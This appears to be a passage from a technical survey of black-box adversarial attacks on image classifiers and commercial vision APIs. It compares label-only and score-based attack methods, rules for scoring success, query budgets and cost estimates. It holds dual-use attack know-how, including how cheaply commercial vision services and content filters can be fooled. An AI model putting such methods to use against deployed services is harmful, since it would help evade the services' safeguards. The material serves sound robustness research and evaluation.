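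The 54-fold increase comes almost entirely from the substitute score. Each gradient needs 50 scores, and each substitute score takes 50 noisy copies, which makes 2,500 queries per gradient. At that rate, 2.7 million queries are enough for 1,080 gradients, while the top-score attack used about 990. The label-only attack therefore took a similar number of steps but used 50 times as many queries for each. This suggested that label-only attacks could need far fewer queries if they stopped estimating substitute scores.

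### Walking along the decision boundary

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published at about the same time, uses the label directly. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of all pictures where the target's answer changes. The attack starts from a picture that already has the label the attacker wants, or any wrong label if the attack is untargeted. It then alternates between random steps along the boundary and small steps towards the original picture, discarding any step that loses the label.

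Most of the steps achieve little because they are random. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, say this blind search makes the attack's query efficiency extremely low.

HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2020), estimates which way the boundary faces before it moves:

1. Find a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the adversarial picture and the original. Ten queries locate the boundary to about a thousandth of the line's length.
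2. Send randomly changed copies of this point. Each label shows on which side of the boundary the copy lies.
3. Average the random directions, reversing those that led to the wrong side. The result approximates the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
4. Step in this direction, away from the boundary, and halve the line to the original again.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the picture lies exactly on the boundary and any rise in the score gives the wanted label. Both (1, 1) and (1, −1) raise the score, so neither has its sign flipped, and their average is (1, 0), about 18 degrees from the true gradient (3, −1). The labels show that both directions help, but not that (1, −1) helps twice as much. Averaging more random directions brings the estimate closer to the gradient, so HopSkipJump still uses many queries at each point.

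### Searching over signs

RayS, another label-only attack, considers only perturbations that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. This is less restrictive than it sounds, since the perturbations that white-box attacks find under a per-pixel limit often have this form. The attacker has to choose a sign for each pixel value and wants the pattern $d$ that reaches a wrong label with the smallest change:

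$$g(d) = \min\{\, r > 0 : \text{the target mislabels } x + r\,d \,\}$$

RayS measures $g(d)$ by halving the interval, as in step 1 of HopSkipJump. It starts with every sign positive, flips the signs of large blocks, then smaller ones, and keeps each flip that shortens the distance. If the two-pixel score has to rise by 1 to change the label, the pattern (+, +) needs a change of 0.5 per value, because each unit of change adds only 2 to the score. Flipping the second sign lowers this to 0.25, so RayS keeps the flip and has found the signs of the gradient without using any scores.

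Measuring the exact distance for every pattern wastes queries. ADBA, a later attack, compares two patterns directly and stops as soon as one fails at a distance where the other works. DPAttack (Liu et al., 2026) instead improves the starting pattern, deriving it from the picture's frequencies without using any queries. This pattern consists of patches, each with a single sign, that stay together during the search.

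They tested untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 as the target and a bound of 0.05. The table shows success rates under three query budgets and, for the budget of 1,000, the median number of queries used by successful attacks:

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 20.5% | 23.0% | 150 |
| RayS | 25.0% | 89.5% | 97.5% | 226 |
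| ADBA | 49.5% | 93.5% | 99.0% | 97 |
| DPAttack | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 36 |

These results are for a version of DPAttack that uses about 15 queries per image to choose its block size. A version with a fixed block size succeeded on 37% of images within ten queries, but the researchers picked the size that had performed best across the query budgets. An attacker facing an unfamiliar service would not know that size in advance.

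DPAttack also did well on harder targets. Against a large CLIP model that classified everyday objects, it succeeded on 50% of pictures within 100 queries and 78.5% within 1,000. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, it succeeded on 48.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries.

HopSkipJump's low success rate reflects the test as much as the attack. Suya and colleagues find that methods that estimate a gradient, as HopSkipJump does, do better when the goal is the smallest possible perturbation, while gradient-free methods tend to do better under a fixed limit on the change to each pixel value. A test with such a limit should therefore not use HopSkipJump as its sole label-only attack.

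For untargeted attacks, hiding the scores now gives little protection. DPAttack's successful attacks took an average of 131 queries under the budget of 1,000, close to the 126 that Yin and colleagues measured for Square Attack with full scores. The comparison is rough because the target networks were different, but the very large gap of 2018 is gone. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones, citing Ilyas and colleagues. That claim looks out of date for untargeted attacks, though it probably still holds for targeted ones.

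### Targeted attacks that see only labels

Moving an image far enough in almost any direction produces some wrong label, but very few directions produce a particular one. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this by moving ImageNet pictures along sign patterns, each time with a randomly chosen target class. Of the patterns built from a photograph of some other class, 0.5% reached the target class at any distance, compared with 10.1% of those built from a photograph of the target class.

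Their attack therefore begins with reference photographs of the wanted class. It adds noise to a photograph, rotates it, crops it or shifts its colours, and takes the signs of the differences between the result and the original picture. It tests this pattern of signs with one query, at a single distance. If the target returns the wanted label, the attack accepts the pattern and refines it with the search from RayS. Otherwise, it tries another variation.

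Varying the photographs matters because similar patterns tend to fail together. In a trial with 200 strongly varied patterns per picture, at least one pattern worked in 55% of the sets for ImageNet, compared with 6% of the sets that RayS generated.

These are the targeted success rates within 5,000 queries. The middle column shows the best of five earlier label-only attacks, each with at most one reference photograph:

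| Dataset | Bound | Best earlier attack | GuidedRay, one photograph | GuidedRay, more photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 69.5% | 81.0% | 91.1% (10) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 26.1% | 30.4% | 49.1% (50) |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 35.5% | 40.2% | 77.4% (30) |

On ImageNet, using 30 photographs instead of one raised success by 37 points, while switching from HopSkipJump, the best earlier attack there, to GuidedRay raised it by only about five. Yuan and colleagues did not give the earlier attacks additional photographs, so part of the advantage in the last column may come from the extra photographs. A test should state how many photographs the attacker had and count the queries needed to confirm that the target gives them the wanted label, which GuidedRay assumes.

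The ImageNet bound of 0.2 allows pixel values to change by up to 51 steps out of 255, four times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used. HopSkipJump reached 35.5% in this targeted test but only about 20% in the easier untargeted test with a bound of 0.05, so the looser bound makes a large difference. GuidedRay's results therefore do not show that targeted label-only attacks now work in a few thousand queries at 0.05. Adversarial training also remains a strong obstacle. GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

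### A top-k attack that lost to labels alone

Since top-k feedback includes everything in label-only feedback and more, the best top-k attack should be at least as good as the best label-only attack. To test whether this holds in practice, Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a service that returns only the top label and its score, the same feedback that Ilyas and colleagues had used to test their top-k attack.

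Like the NES version, the adapted attack starts from a random picture of the wanted class and moves towards the original. It changes the picture with Square Attack's random squares instead of gradient steps. The NES version's rule for when to tighten the limit did not work with these squares, so Suya and colleagues replaced it with a threshold that starts at 1 and halves whenever ten attempts in a row fail to bring the picture closer.

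With a budget of 100,000 queries per image, the adapted attack clearly beat the NES version as the number of queries grew, but it mostly lost to SignFlip, a label-only attack that randomly flips the signs of the perturbation. SignFlip kept the target label in first place and ignored its score. Suya and colleagues also tried adding the score to label-only attacks, but their first experiments suggested that this is not easy.

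A better top-k attack should be possible. In the survey, the best label-only attack reaches 20% targeted success within 10,000 queries, while full-score attacks succeed on nearly every image. The adapted attack reached over 30%, apparently with more queries. Even one score should help, but as of 2023 nobody had found a good way to use it in a targeted attack.

A test should therefore include at least one attack that uses less information than the service provides. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so an evaluation that tries only score-based attacks may make a service look safer than it is. It may also credit a new top-k attack with an advance that a label-only attack had already made. For tests with a limit per pixel value, the results above suggest this selection:

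| The service returns | Untargeted attacks to run | Targeted attacks to run |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | Square Attack, DPAttack | Square Attack, SignFlip |
| Top k scores | Square Attack, DPAttack | Adapted Square Attack, SignFlip, GuidedRay |
| Labels only | DPAttack, ADBA | SignFlip, GuidedRay |

The phrase "top-k attack" can also refer to the attacker's goal. In *GSBA$^K$* (2025), an untargeted attack must push the correct labels out of the target's first $K$ places, and a targeted attack must fill all $K$ places with labels chosen beforehand. These goals are hard, but the attacker sees the class probabilities. An attack on a service with top-k feedback may have a much easier goal, such as changing only the first label.

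### When the list of labels is unknown

An untargeted attack doesn't need the target's label list, because the attacker only has to know the labels the target returns. The attacker sends the original picture, notes those labels and tries to make them disappear.

A targeted attacker needs a label that the target service can return and a picture that gets that label, because the targeted top-k and label-only attacks start from such a picture or use it to choose a direction.

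If the attacker sends a photograph of a dog and the service returns "dog" among its labels, that one query shows that the label exists and that the photograph can serve as the starting picture. Ilyas and colleagues began their attack on Google Cloud Vision with such a photograph. If the service returns "dog-like mammal" instead, the attacker can aim for that label or try other photographs.

The number of labels in each answer can also vary, as it did on Google Cloud Vision. NES can use scores that are not probabilities, because it only needs them to change as the image changes. But a shorter list may omit the target label, even if its score has barely changed. The attacker then has to go back to the last image for which the service returned the label and take a smaller step.

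## Deciding what counts as success when the label list is open-ended

An ImageNet network gives one prediction per picture, and the dataset has one correct label for that picture in the same vocabulary, so a program can count the mismatches. A commercial service returns a list of labels in its own words, so the tester has to decide which lists count as a success. The same list can be a success under one reasonable rule and a failure under another.

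### Multiple returns and label inconsistency

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent perturbed ImageNet pictures to the vision services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They identified two reasons why ordinary accuracy does not work for these services, which they call multiple returns and label inconsistency.

"Multiple returns" means the service gives several labels, and the expected one may not come first. Amazon's service labelled a picture of a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three are right, but the result would count as an error if only the top label were scored, and as a success if the top three were.

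Success is also harder to define because the labels' scores need not sum to 1. "Dog" can rise to 91% while "snow" stays at 84%, so a targeted attack can add a wrong label without removing any correct ones.

"Label inconsistency" means that the service's labels differ from the dataset's. The service may return a narrower label, such as "gun" or "knife" for a picture from the class "weapon", or a broader one, such as "sports" for a baseball. The services also differ from each other. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) give the example of a border collie that one service might label "border collie", another "collie" and a third "animal", and they report seeing this happen. They followed the services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months. Their smallest set, of 30 photographs, produced 307 different labels, so a tester can't expect to guess the vocabulary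 beforehand.

### Misclassification rate and matching rate

Mao and colleagues deal with label inconsistency by building a dictionary for each service. For every class $c$ of the dataset, they looked at the labels that the service returned for unperturbed pictures of that class and picked out the relevant ones by hand. Call this set $M_c$. For multiple returns, they ignore labels whose score does not exceed a threshold $\sigma$. If $P$ is the service's output, a set of labels $l$ with scores $s$, then

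$$c \text{ matches } P \iff \text{there is an } (l, s) \in P \text{ with } s > \sigma \text{ and } l \in M_c$$

Now take a perturbed picture with the original class $o$, which the surrogate assigns to the wrong class $t$. The two success measures are

$$\text{misclassification rate} = \frac{\text{pictures for which } o \text{ does not match } P}{\text{pictures sent}}$$

$$\text{matching rate} = \frac{\text{pictures for which } t \text{ matches } P}{\text{pictures sent}}$$

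The misclassification rate measures untargeted success and the matching rate measures targeted success. Here is an example with four perturbed pictures of a keyboard that the surrogate classifies as a cat. The first output comes from a slide by Mao and colleagues, where it illustrates a correct answer to an ordinary picture. The other three are invented. The threshold is 50%, $M_{\text{keyboard}}$ contains "computer keyboard", and $M_{\text{cat}}$ contains "cat".

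| Service's output | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 91%, computer keyboard 89%, computer monitor 80% | no | yes |
| Cat 82%, furniture 64%, computer keyboard 42% | yes | yes |
| Furniture 77%, table 61% | yes | no |
| Computer keyboard 93%, computer monitor 85% | no | no |

Both rates are 2 out of 4, or 50%, but they count different pictures. Only the second output has gained the wrong label and lost the right one, as happens when a targeted attack on a laboratory classifier succeeds. The first output counts as matched even though the service still labels the keyboard. If there really is a cat on the keyboard, as the slide suggests, that picture would count as matched without any attack.

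The threshold also affects the misclassification rate. At 10%, "computer keyboard" would count in the second output, and the rate would fall to 25%. Mao and colleagues chose thresholds that removed as many low-scoring labels as possible without losing much accuracy on clean pictures. They used 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give many of their labels low scores. They advise readers not to rank the services by the results.

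If the dictionary leaves acceptable labels out of $M_c$, the measured misclassification rate is too high and the matching rate too low. If it includes labels that are too broad, the errors are reversed. The published dictionary has some broad entries, such as "Team Sport" and "Athlete" for the class "baseball" and "Van" for the class "engine". Mao and colleagues consider the resulting bias harmless because most misclassification rates were still substantial and all matching rates were still small.

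That argument covers only entries that are too broad. The dictionary is built from the service's answers to clean pictures, so it may also miss a synonym that the service returns only for perturbed ones. The evaluation would then count a correct answer as a successful attack.

### The skiers that became a dog

The best-known targeted attack on such a list is the one Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated on Google Cloud Vision in 2018. The service gave their photograph of skiers several labels related to skiing, including "skiing" and "ski", but not "dog". They arbitrarily chose "dog" as the target label and ran their top-k attack, starting from a photograph of a dog. The bound was 0.1, twice that of their laboratory tests, so each pixel value could differ from the photograph of skiers by up to 25 steps out of 255.

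The finished picture looks like the skiers. The service returned nine labels for it:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Dog | 91% |
| Dog Like Mammal | 87% |
| Snow | 84% |
| Arctic | 70% |
| Winter | 67% |
| Ice | 65% |
| Fun | 60% |
| Freezing | 60% |
| Glacial Landform | 50% |

The labels no longer include "skiing" or "ski", and the top two are names for a dog. Six of the nine still describe a cold, snowy scene. Someone searching a photo collection would still find this image under winter pictures, but not under skiing.

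The demonstration shows that a targeted attack on a large commercial service was possible in 2018 without access to the label list, the training data or the scores of lower-ranked labels. It does not give a success rate. Ilyas and colleagues do not say how they chose the picture, whether they tried others or how many queries this one took. Even if they had fixed the picture and the label in advance, one success in one attempt would give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 2.5% to 100%.

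It also does not show that the attack would work at the laboratory bound of 0.05. Mao and colleagues also used a bound of 0.1 and found that it left mild noise patterns that people could notice.

### One output under five rules

The simplest rule is that an untargeted attack succeeds if the top label changes. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) used this rule on Google Cloud Vision, and so did *StyLess* (2023), because the service lacks some of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

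If an untargeted attack only has to change the top label, a near-synonym is enough. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, point out that such an attack can succeed by turning an Egyptian cat into a Persian cat, and Google's service has many labels that are almost redundant. A change from "border collie" to "collie" would also count. If the original top label was wrong, even an attack that corrects it counts as a success.

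A stricter rule requires the original picture's three highest-scoring labels to disappear. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced SimBA, and *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) both used this rule on Google's service. Their attacks lower the score of whichever of the three labels currently ranks highest. SimBA turned a picture with camera-related labels into one with weapon-related labels, and the later attack removed every panda-related label from a picture of a panda. Both results are convincing, but they go beyond what the rule requires.

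In 2017, Google's service returned the labels "mammal", "gazelle" and "vertebrate" for a photograph of a gazelle, followed by "wildlife", "springbok", "impala", "fauna" and "antelope". An attack that removed only the first three labels would satisfy the rule, although the service would still return "antelope".

Under the strictest rule for untargeted attacks, an attack succeeds only if no label with the original meaning remains. Mao and colleagues' misclassification rate is a version of this rule that uses $M_c$ to define the original meaning. The difficulty is deciding which labels share that meaning. In *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022), one attack on a laboratory network removed the label "boat" but left the broader labels above it, so it failed under this rule if those labels count as part of the original meaning.

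Evaluators of targeted attacks have a similar choice. They can require the target label to come first, as in the ImageNet tests of Ilyas and colleagues, or accept it anywhere in the list. The matching rate counts the label anywhere in the list, subject to a minimum score.

These are the verdicts on the skiers:

| Rule | Verdict on the 2018 output | Can a synonym satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Top label changed | success | yes, a single one |
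| Original top three labels removed | failure if "snow" or another surviving label was among the three, otherwise success | yes, if synonyms replace all three or remain lower down |
| Wanted label first | success | only if the wanted label also fits the original |
| Wanted label anywhere | success | only if the wanted label also fits the original |
| No label of the original meaning left | success if the meaning is "skiing", failure if it includes the snowy scene | only if the tester's list of words omits it |

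The two targeted rules agree here, but they would have disagreed if "snow" had scored 92% instead of 84%. "Dog" would then have come second, and only the looser rule would have counted a success. Synonyms can also make a successful targeted attack look like a failure. If "dog like mammal" had come first and "dog" second, a program looking for the exact word "dog" at the top would have recorded a failure.

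Success rates measured under different rules are therefore hard to compare. On Google Cloud Vision, SimBA reached 70% and the 2020 attack 84% with the top-three rule, while Cai and colleagues reached 91% and *StyLess* 85.2% with the top-label rule. The top-label rule is easier to meet, which may explain part of the difference.

*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) suggests grading errors by severity. It arranges the labels in a tree and measures the distance between the right and wrong answers, so confusing two breeds of dog counts as less severe than confusing a dog with a lorry. This method would work well for testing a commercial service, but the tester would need a tree that contains the service's labels, including those that appear only during the attack.

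### Pictures that nobody attacked

An output can satisfy a success rule for reasons unrelated to the attack. The service may have mislabelled the picture from the start, or it may have changed since the tester recorded the original labels. Almost any perturbation as large as the attack's might have had the same effect. A test needs control pictures to measure how often each of these happens.

The first step is to keep only pictures that the service labels correctly before the attack. Cai and colleagues used 100 such pictures. Mao and colleagues divide by all pictures sent, so their misclassification rate also includes pictures that the service would have failed to match without the attack. The tester should report how many pictures were removed, because if the service lacks many of the dataset's classes, the remaining pictures may be unrepresentative.

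The tester should then send each clean picture twice, once before the attack and once at the end. Cummaudo and colleagues found that a service's top label for the same picture can change over time. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) describes the kinds of change. A service may replace a label with a broader or narrower one, or with one for another aspect of the picture, such as its colour. The list may grow or shrink, and scores may move far enough to cross a threshold. Any of these changes could satisfy the top-label rule without an attack. Two of the three services also changed how they capitalised labels during the 11 months, so a program that compares labels should first convert them to lower case.

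Random noise was one of the first attacks on Google's service. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) used impulse noise, which replaces a random share of the pixel values with 0 or 255. The noise started at 5% of the values and rose 5 points at a time until the service returned completely different labels. For 100 ImageNet pictures, this took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was enough for every picture. With 10% noise, the labels for a picture of a gazelle became "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower". An averaging filter restored the original labels and scores almost exactly.

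Hosseini and colleagues thus satisfied a very strict rule without using a surrogate, a gradient or the service's scores. Their noise was far larger than a modern bound permits, since it would change a pixel value of 120 to 0 or 255. But noise within a bound can also cause many errors. Mao and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1, drawing new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. Google misclassified 39.1% of the resulting pictures, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%. Their regular attacks averaged only about 23% at Google, though some of those make much smaller changes.

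Their patterns were not quite a control, because the surrogate helped to select them. A proper control uses the first random pattern drawn. It should match the attack in both overall (Euclidean) size and the largest change to a pixel value, since Mao and colleagues found that overall size was much more closely related to misclassification than the largest change was. Noise drawn evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ is too weak a control for an attack that moves every value by the full $\epsilon$, because its overall size is only $1/\sqrt{3}$ as large, or 58%. A simple solution is to give each entry of the attack's perturbation a random sign. This keeps the size of the change at every pixel value, apart from clipping, but destroys the pattern that the attack computed.

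The last control is for ordinary image processing. If the tester resizes the attacked pictures or saves them as JPEGs, the clean pictures should go through the same steps. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) found that even a simple rotation can change the labels that Google's service returns.

The report should state how often each control satisfied the success rule. It can then give the number of pictures on which the attack succeeded and every control failed. Suppose the attack satisfies the rule on 85 of 100 pictures, and at least one control satisfies it on 20, including 18 of those 85. Only the attack then succeeds on the other 67. This count is cautious because the attack may also have had its own effect on some of the 18.

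### A rule for each kind of test

The best rule for an untargeted test is that no label with the original meaning may remain, checked against two word lists instead of one. The narrow list contains only exact names for the object and their synonyms. The wide list adds more specific terms, more general terms and close relatives. For the gazelle, the narrow list is just "gazelle", and the wide list adds "antelope", "springbok", "impala", "mammal", "vertebrate", "wildlife" and "fauna".

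Neither list is right on its own. With the narrow list, a picture that the service still calls an antelope counts as a success. With the wide list, turning the gazelle into a lion counts as a failure, because a lion is also a mammal. But the bias that Mao and colleagues describe becomes useful here, since the two errors have opposite signs. If the narrow list contains only acceptable labels and the wide list contains all of them, then

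$$\text{rate with wide list} \;\leq\; \text{true rate} \;\leq\; \text{rate with narrow list}$$

Both rates should be calculated on the pictures whose clean output includes a label from the narrow list. A claim that a service is vulnerable should be based on the lower rate. If the dataset's label names an object or an activity, neither list should include labels for the background, such as "snow" in the picture of the skiers, because the attack was not meant to change them.

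A targeted attack should count as a success only if the target label ranks first and no label from the narrow list for the original remains. The target label also needs its own list of synonyms, none of which may appear in the output for the clean image. A tie for first place should count as a failure. The 2018 output meets these criteria, since "dog" was absent before the attack and ranked first after it, and both skiing labels were gone. Evaluators should separately report how often the target label appears anywhere in the list, because an application that searches for a single label may ignore its rank.

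Some applications need a different main rule. For a filter that blocks violent pictures, an attack succeeds if the labels that trigger the filter disappear, whatever else the service returns. Brunner and colleagues note that a label-only attack can work with any yes-or-no rule applied to the output, including one that covers a whole group of labels. The attack can therefore use the same rule that the tester will use to score it.

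The tester should fix the lists, the threshold and the maximum number of labels requested before sending the first perturbed picture. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to decide that "dog like mammal" counts after seeing it in the output. Unexpected labels will still turn up, and someone who doesn't know whether they came from an attack or a control can judge whether they mean the same as the original class. Mao and colleagues released their dictionary along with their code, so anyone who disagrees with an entry can change it and recalculate the rates.

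## Counting queries: budgets, failures, cost and monitoring

An attack's success rate depends on how many queries it may send for each picture, as well as on the rule for what counts as success. On an ImageNet ResNet, Feng and colleagues found that CG-Attack had succeeded on about half of the pictures after 21 queries, while SignHunter needed 48. At the limit of 10,000 queries, SignHunter had succeeded on every picture and CG-Attack on 97.3% of them. A test with a limit of 30 queries would probably have ranked CG-Attack first instead.

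### Failures in the Imagga test

Commercial services charge for requests, so tests on them tend to have small query budgets. Feng and colleagues allowed 500 queries per picture when they attacked the tagging service Imagga. They drew 20 pictures at random from ImageNet's validation set and counted an attack as a success if the clean picture's top three labels disappeared from the list. Their method, CG-Attack, used a network trained with four ImageNet surrogates. They describe the test as open-set with other classes, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

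These are the results for seven of the eleven attacks. The last column is a recalculation that charges 500 queries for each failure:

| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, failures at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | yes | 85% | 75.7 | 139 |
| TREMBA | yes | 65% | 87.2 | 232 |
| SimBA | no | 70% | 155.3 | 259 |
| SignHunter | no | 50% | 127.5 | 314 |
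| P-RGF | yes | 45% | 194.3 | 362 |
| Subspace | yes | 55% | 274.2 | 376 |
| NES | no | 30% | 373.2 | 462 |

By the published means, SignHunter is faster than SimBA. But those means leave out failures, and SignHunter failed on ten of the 20 pictures. If $s$ is the success rate, $\bar{q}$ the mean over successes and $B$ the budget, the mean over all pictures is

$$\bar{q}_B = s\,\bar{q} + (1-s)\,B$$

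For SignHunter this gives 0.5 × 127.5 + 0.5 × 500 = 314, and for SimBA 0.7 × 155.3 + 0.3 × 500 = 259, so their order reverses. SignHunter would still have the lower average only if each failure counted as fewer than 225 queries, but an attack that runs to the limit uses all 500.

The adjusted mean is still a lower bound on the number of queries the attack would need without a limit, because an attack that has failed on a picture after 500 queries might succeed on the 501st or never. It also depends heavily on the budget. On the ImageNet ResNet, counting each of CG-Attack's few failures as 10,000 queries more than doubles its average. Adjusted means are therefore comparable only between attacks with the same budget.

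An attacker who needs only one working picture, no matter which, cares about queries per success. Dividing the adjusted mean by the success rate gives 164 for CG-Attack, 370 for SimBA and 628 for SignHunter.

Published query counts are worth checking for consistency. Feng and colleagues report that AdvFlow, another hybrid attack, succeeded on 35% of the Imagga pictures, with a median of 143 queries and a mean of 368.6. That is seven successes. Four took at most 143 queries and the other three at most 500, the query limit, so their mean can't exceed 296. Perhaps AdvFlow's mean includes the failures, or its runs went over the limit. The table leaves AdvFlow out because the reported numbers do not fit the stated definition.

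### The curve of success against queries

Any single average hides the effect of the budget. A better way to report a query attack is a curve $S(b)$, the share of pictures that the attack has fooled after at most $b$ queries. Feng and colleagues drew such curves for their CIFAR-10 tests. The reader can pick any budget up to the limit and see which attack leads there, and can also recover the adjusted mean, which is the area above the curve:

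$$\bar{q}_B = \sum_{b=0}^{B-1} \left(1 - S(b)\right)$$

Before division by the number of pictures, a picture that takes three queries adds 1 to this sum at $b$ = 0, 1 and 2, and a picture on which the attack fails adds 1 at every step up to the budget.

The medians from Imagga give one point on each curve. CG-Attack succeeded on 17 of the 20 pictures with a median of 21 queries, so after 21 queries it had fooled at least nine of the 20, or 45%. SignHunter's median of 71 queries covers only its ten successes, so after 71 queries it had fooled about a quarter of the pictures.

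The curve also shows when an attacker should give up. Someone who ran CG-Attack on the same 20 pictures and stopped after 21 queries on each would use at most 420 queries and succeed on at least nine pictures. That is fewer than 47 queries per success, compared with 164 at the full budget. A provider that judges its risk from the average over 500 queries would overestimate how many queries per success an attacker needs when they have plenty of pictures to choose from.

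Results at the left end of the curve, where query budgets are smallest, need to be compared with the noise controls from the previous section. Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of pictures against an ImageNet network with its first query, which adds a random pattern before the target has returned any answer. Some success at a tiny budget may therefore have little to do with how well an attack uses feedback.

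### How much 20 pictures can show

CG-Attack fooled 17 of the 20 pictures and SimBA 14. To see how far chance could have moved these numbers, a tester can compute a 95% confidence interval. The textbook formula gives 69% to 101% for 17 out of 20, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

$$\frac{s + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

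With $n$ = 20 pictures, it gives these ranges:

| Attack | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% |
| SimBA | 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| TREMBA | 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% |
| SignHunter | 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% |
| NES | 6 of 20 | 15% to 52% |

The intervals describe each attack separately. They are a poor way to compare two attacks that ran on the same pictures, because some pictures are easy for both attacks and some are hard for both. A paired test looks only at the pictures on which exactly one of the two succeeded. If the attacks were equally good, each of those pictures would be a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. (This is the exact form of McNemar's test.)

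CG-Attack succeeded on three more pictures than SimBA on Imagga, but this test can't establish that it is the better attack. The evidence would be strongest if CG-Attack succeeded on every picture that SimBA did, plus three more. Even then, if the two attacks were equally good, the same attack would win all three of those pictures by chance with a probability of 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%.

CG-Attack succeeded on seven more pictures than SignHunter, but whether that lead could plausibly be chance depends on the results for individual pictures. If SignHunter succeeded on none of the three pictures that CG-Attack missed, the pictures on which only one attack succeeded split 7 to 0, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 1.6% of the time. If SignHunter succeeded on all three, the split is 10 to 3, and the probability is 9%. The success rates are the same either way, so they can't show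 which case applies. A report should publish the outcome and query count for every picture.

A later test ran SimBA and SignHunter on Imagga again, with 100 pictures and the same rule and budget. SignHunter succeeded on 51 pictures and SimBA on 45. When each failure is counted as 500 queries, SignHunter averaged 268 queries and SimBA 317. SignHunter therefore did better on both measures, whereas SimBA had done better on both in the test with 20 pictures. The versions or settings of the attacks may have differed, but chance alone could explain the reversal.

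A tester who used a separate set of pictures for each attack would need about 120 pictures per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 85% and 70%. If both attacks used the same pictures, about 50 would be enough in the best case, where the weaker attack never succeeds on a picture that the stronger one fails on.

### Giving every attack the same surrogates

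Only some of the attacks on Imagga used surrogates, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of a search method from the benefit of surrogates. Suya and colleagues examined a similar case with ODS-RGF, an attack that estimates a gradient from queries, as RGF does, but uses surrogates to choose the directions it tries. Its inventors had found that it needed fewer queries than plain Square Attack, which uses no surrogates.

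Suya and colleagues repeated the comparison and added their transfer-first version of Square Attack, which uses the same four surrogates:

| Attack | Use of the four surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | to choose directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | to compute a first attempt | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs half as many queries as plain Square Attack, but the simple combination needs less than a tenth as many as ODS-RGF. ODS-RGF beat the plain attack because it had surrogates, and it used them less well than the simple combination did.

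The size of the saving suggests how often the first attempt worked. If the remaining pictures were no harder than average, about 95% must have transferred at once and only about 5% can have needed Square Attack, since 0.05 × 2,317 is about 116. If only 30% transferred to an unfamiliar service, the same calculation would give an average of about 1,620 queries.

None of the eleven attacks tested on Imagga used such a combination, although the four surrogates were available. If a first transfer attempt had succeeded on 46% of the pictures, the same arithmetic would have lowered SimBA's adjusted mean from 259 to 139, equal to CG-Attack's. Whether ordinary transfer attacks reach 46% on Imagga under the three-label rule is unknown, so the test does not show that CG-Attack's learned distribution is worth its extra complexity. Any test of a hybrid attack should include, for comparison, the best query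 attack preceded by a transfer attempt.

### Prices and rate limits

Ilyas and colleagues used Clarifai's filter for indecent pictures to illustrate why the number of queries matters. In 2018, the filter cost at least 2.40 dollars per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, which were free. Prices have not changed enough since then to affect this point. Google Cloud's label requests cost 1.50 dollars per 1,000 at the rate given earlier. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* (June 2026 version) lists 4.50 dollars per 1,000 for a different service, which matches photographs against a product catalogue. In April 2026, Google Cloud set a limit of 1,800 query requests per minute for that service.

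The table applies these figures to the budget of the Imagga test and to the median query counts of the three attacks from 2018. It ignores free allowances and assumes one picture per request:

| Queries for one picture | Clarifai, 2018 | Google labels | Google Product Search | Time at 1,800 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (Imagga budget) | $1.20 | $0.75 | $2.25 | 17 seconds |
| 11,550 (all scores) | $28 | $17 | $52 | 6 minutes |
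| 49,624 (top score) | $119 | $74 | $223 | 28 minutes |
| 2.7 million (label only) | $6,480 | $4,050 | $12,150 | 25 hours |

Cost was an obstacle to the label-only attack of 2018, but it hardly limits an untargeted attack that needs a few hundred queries. Google's free allowance of 1,000 requests a month would cover two pictures at the Imagga budget. Cost also doesn't justify testing only 20 pictures. At Google's label price, running eleven attacks on 20 pictures, with 500 queries per attack on each picture, costs at most $165, and 120 pictures would cost at most $990.

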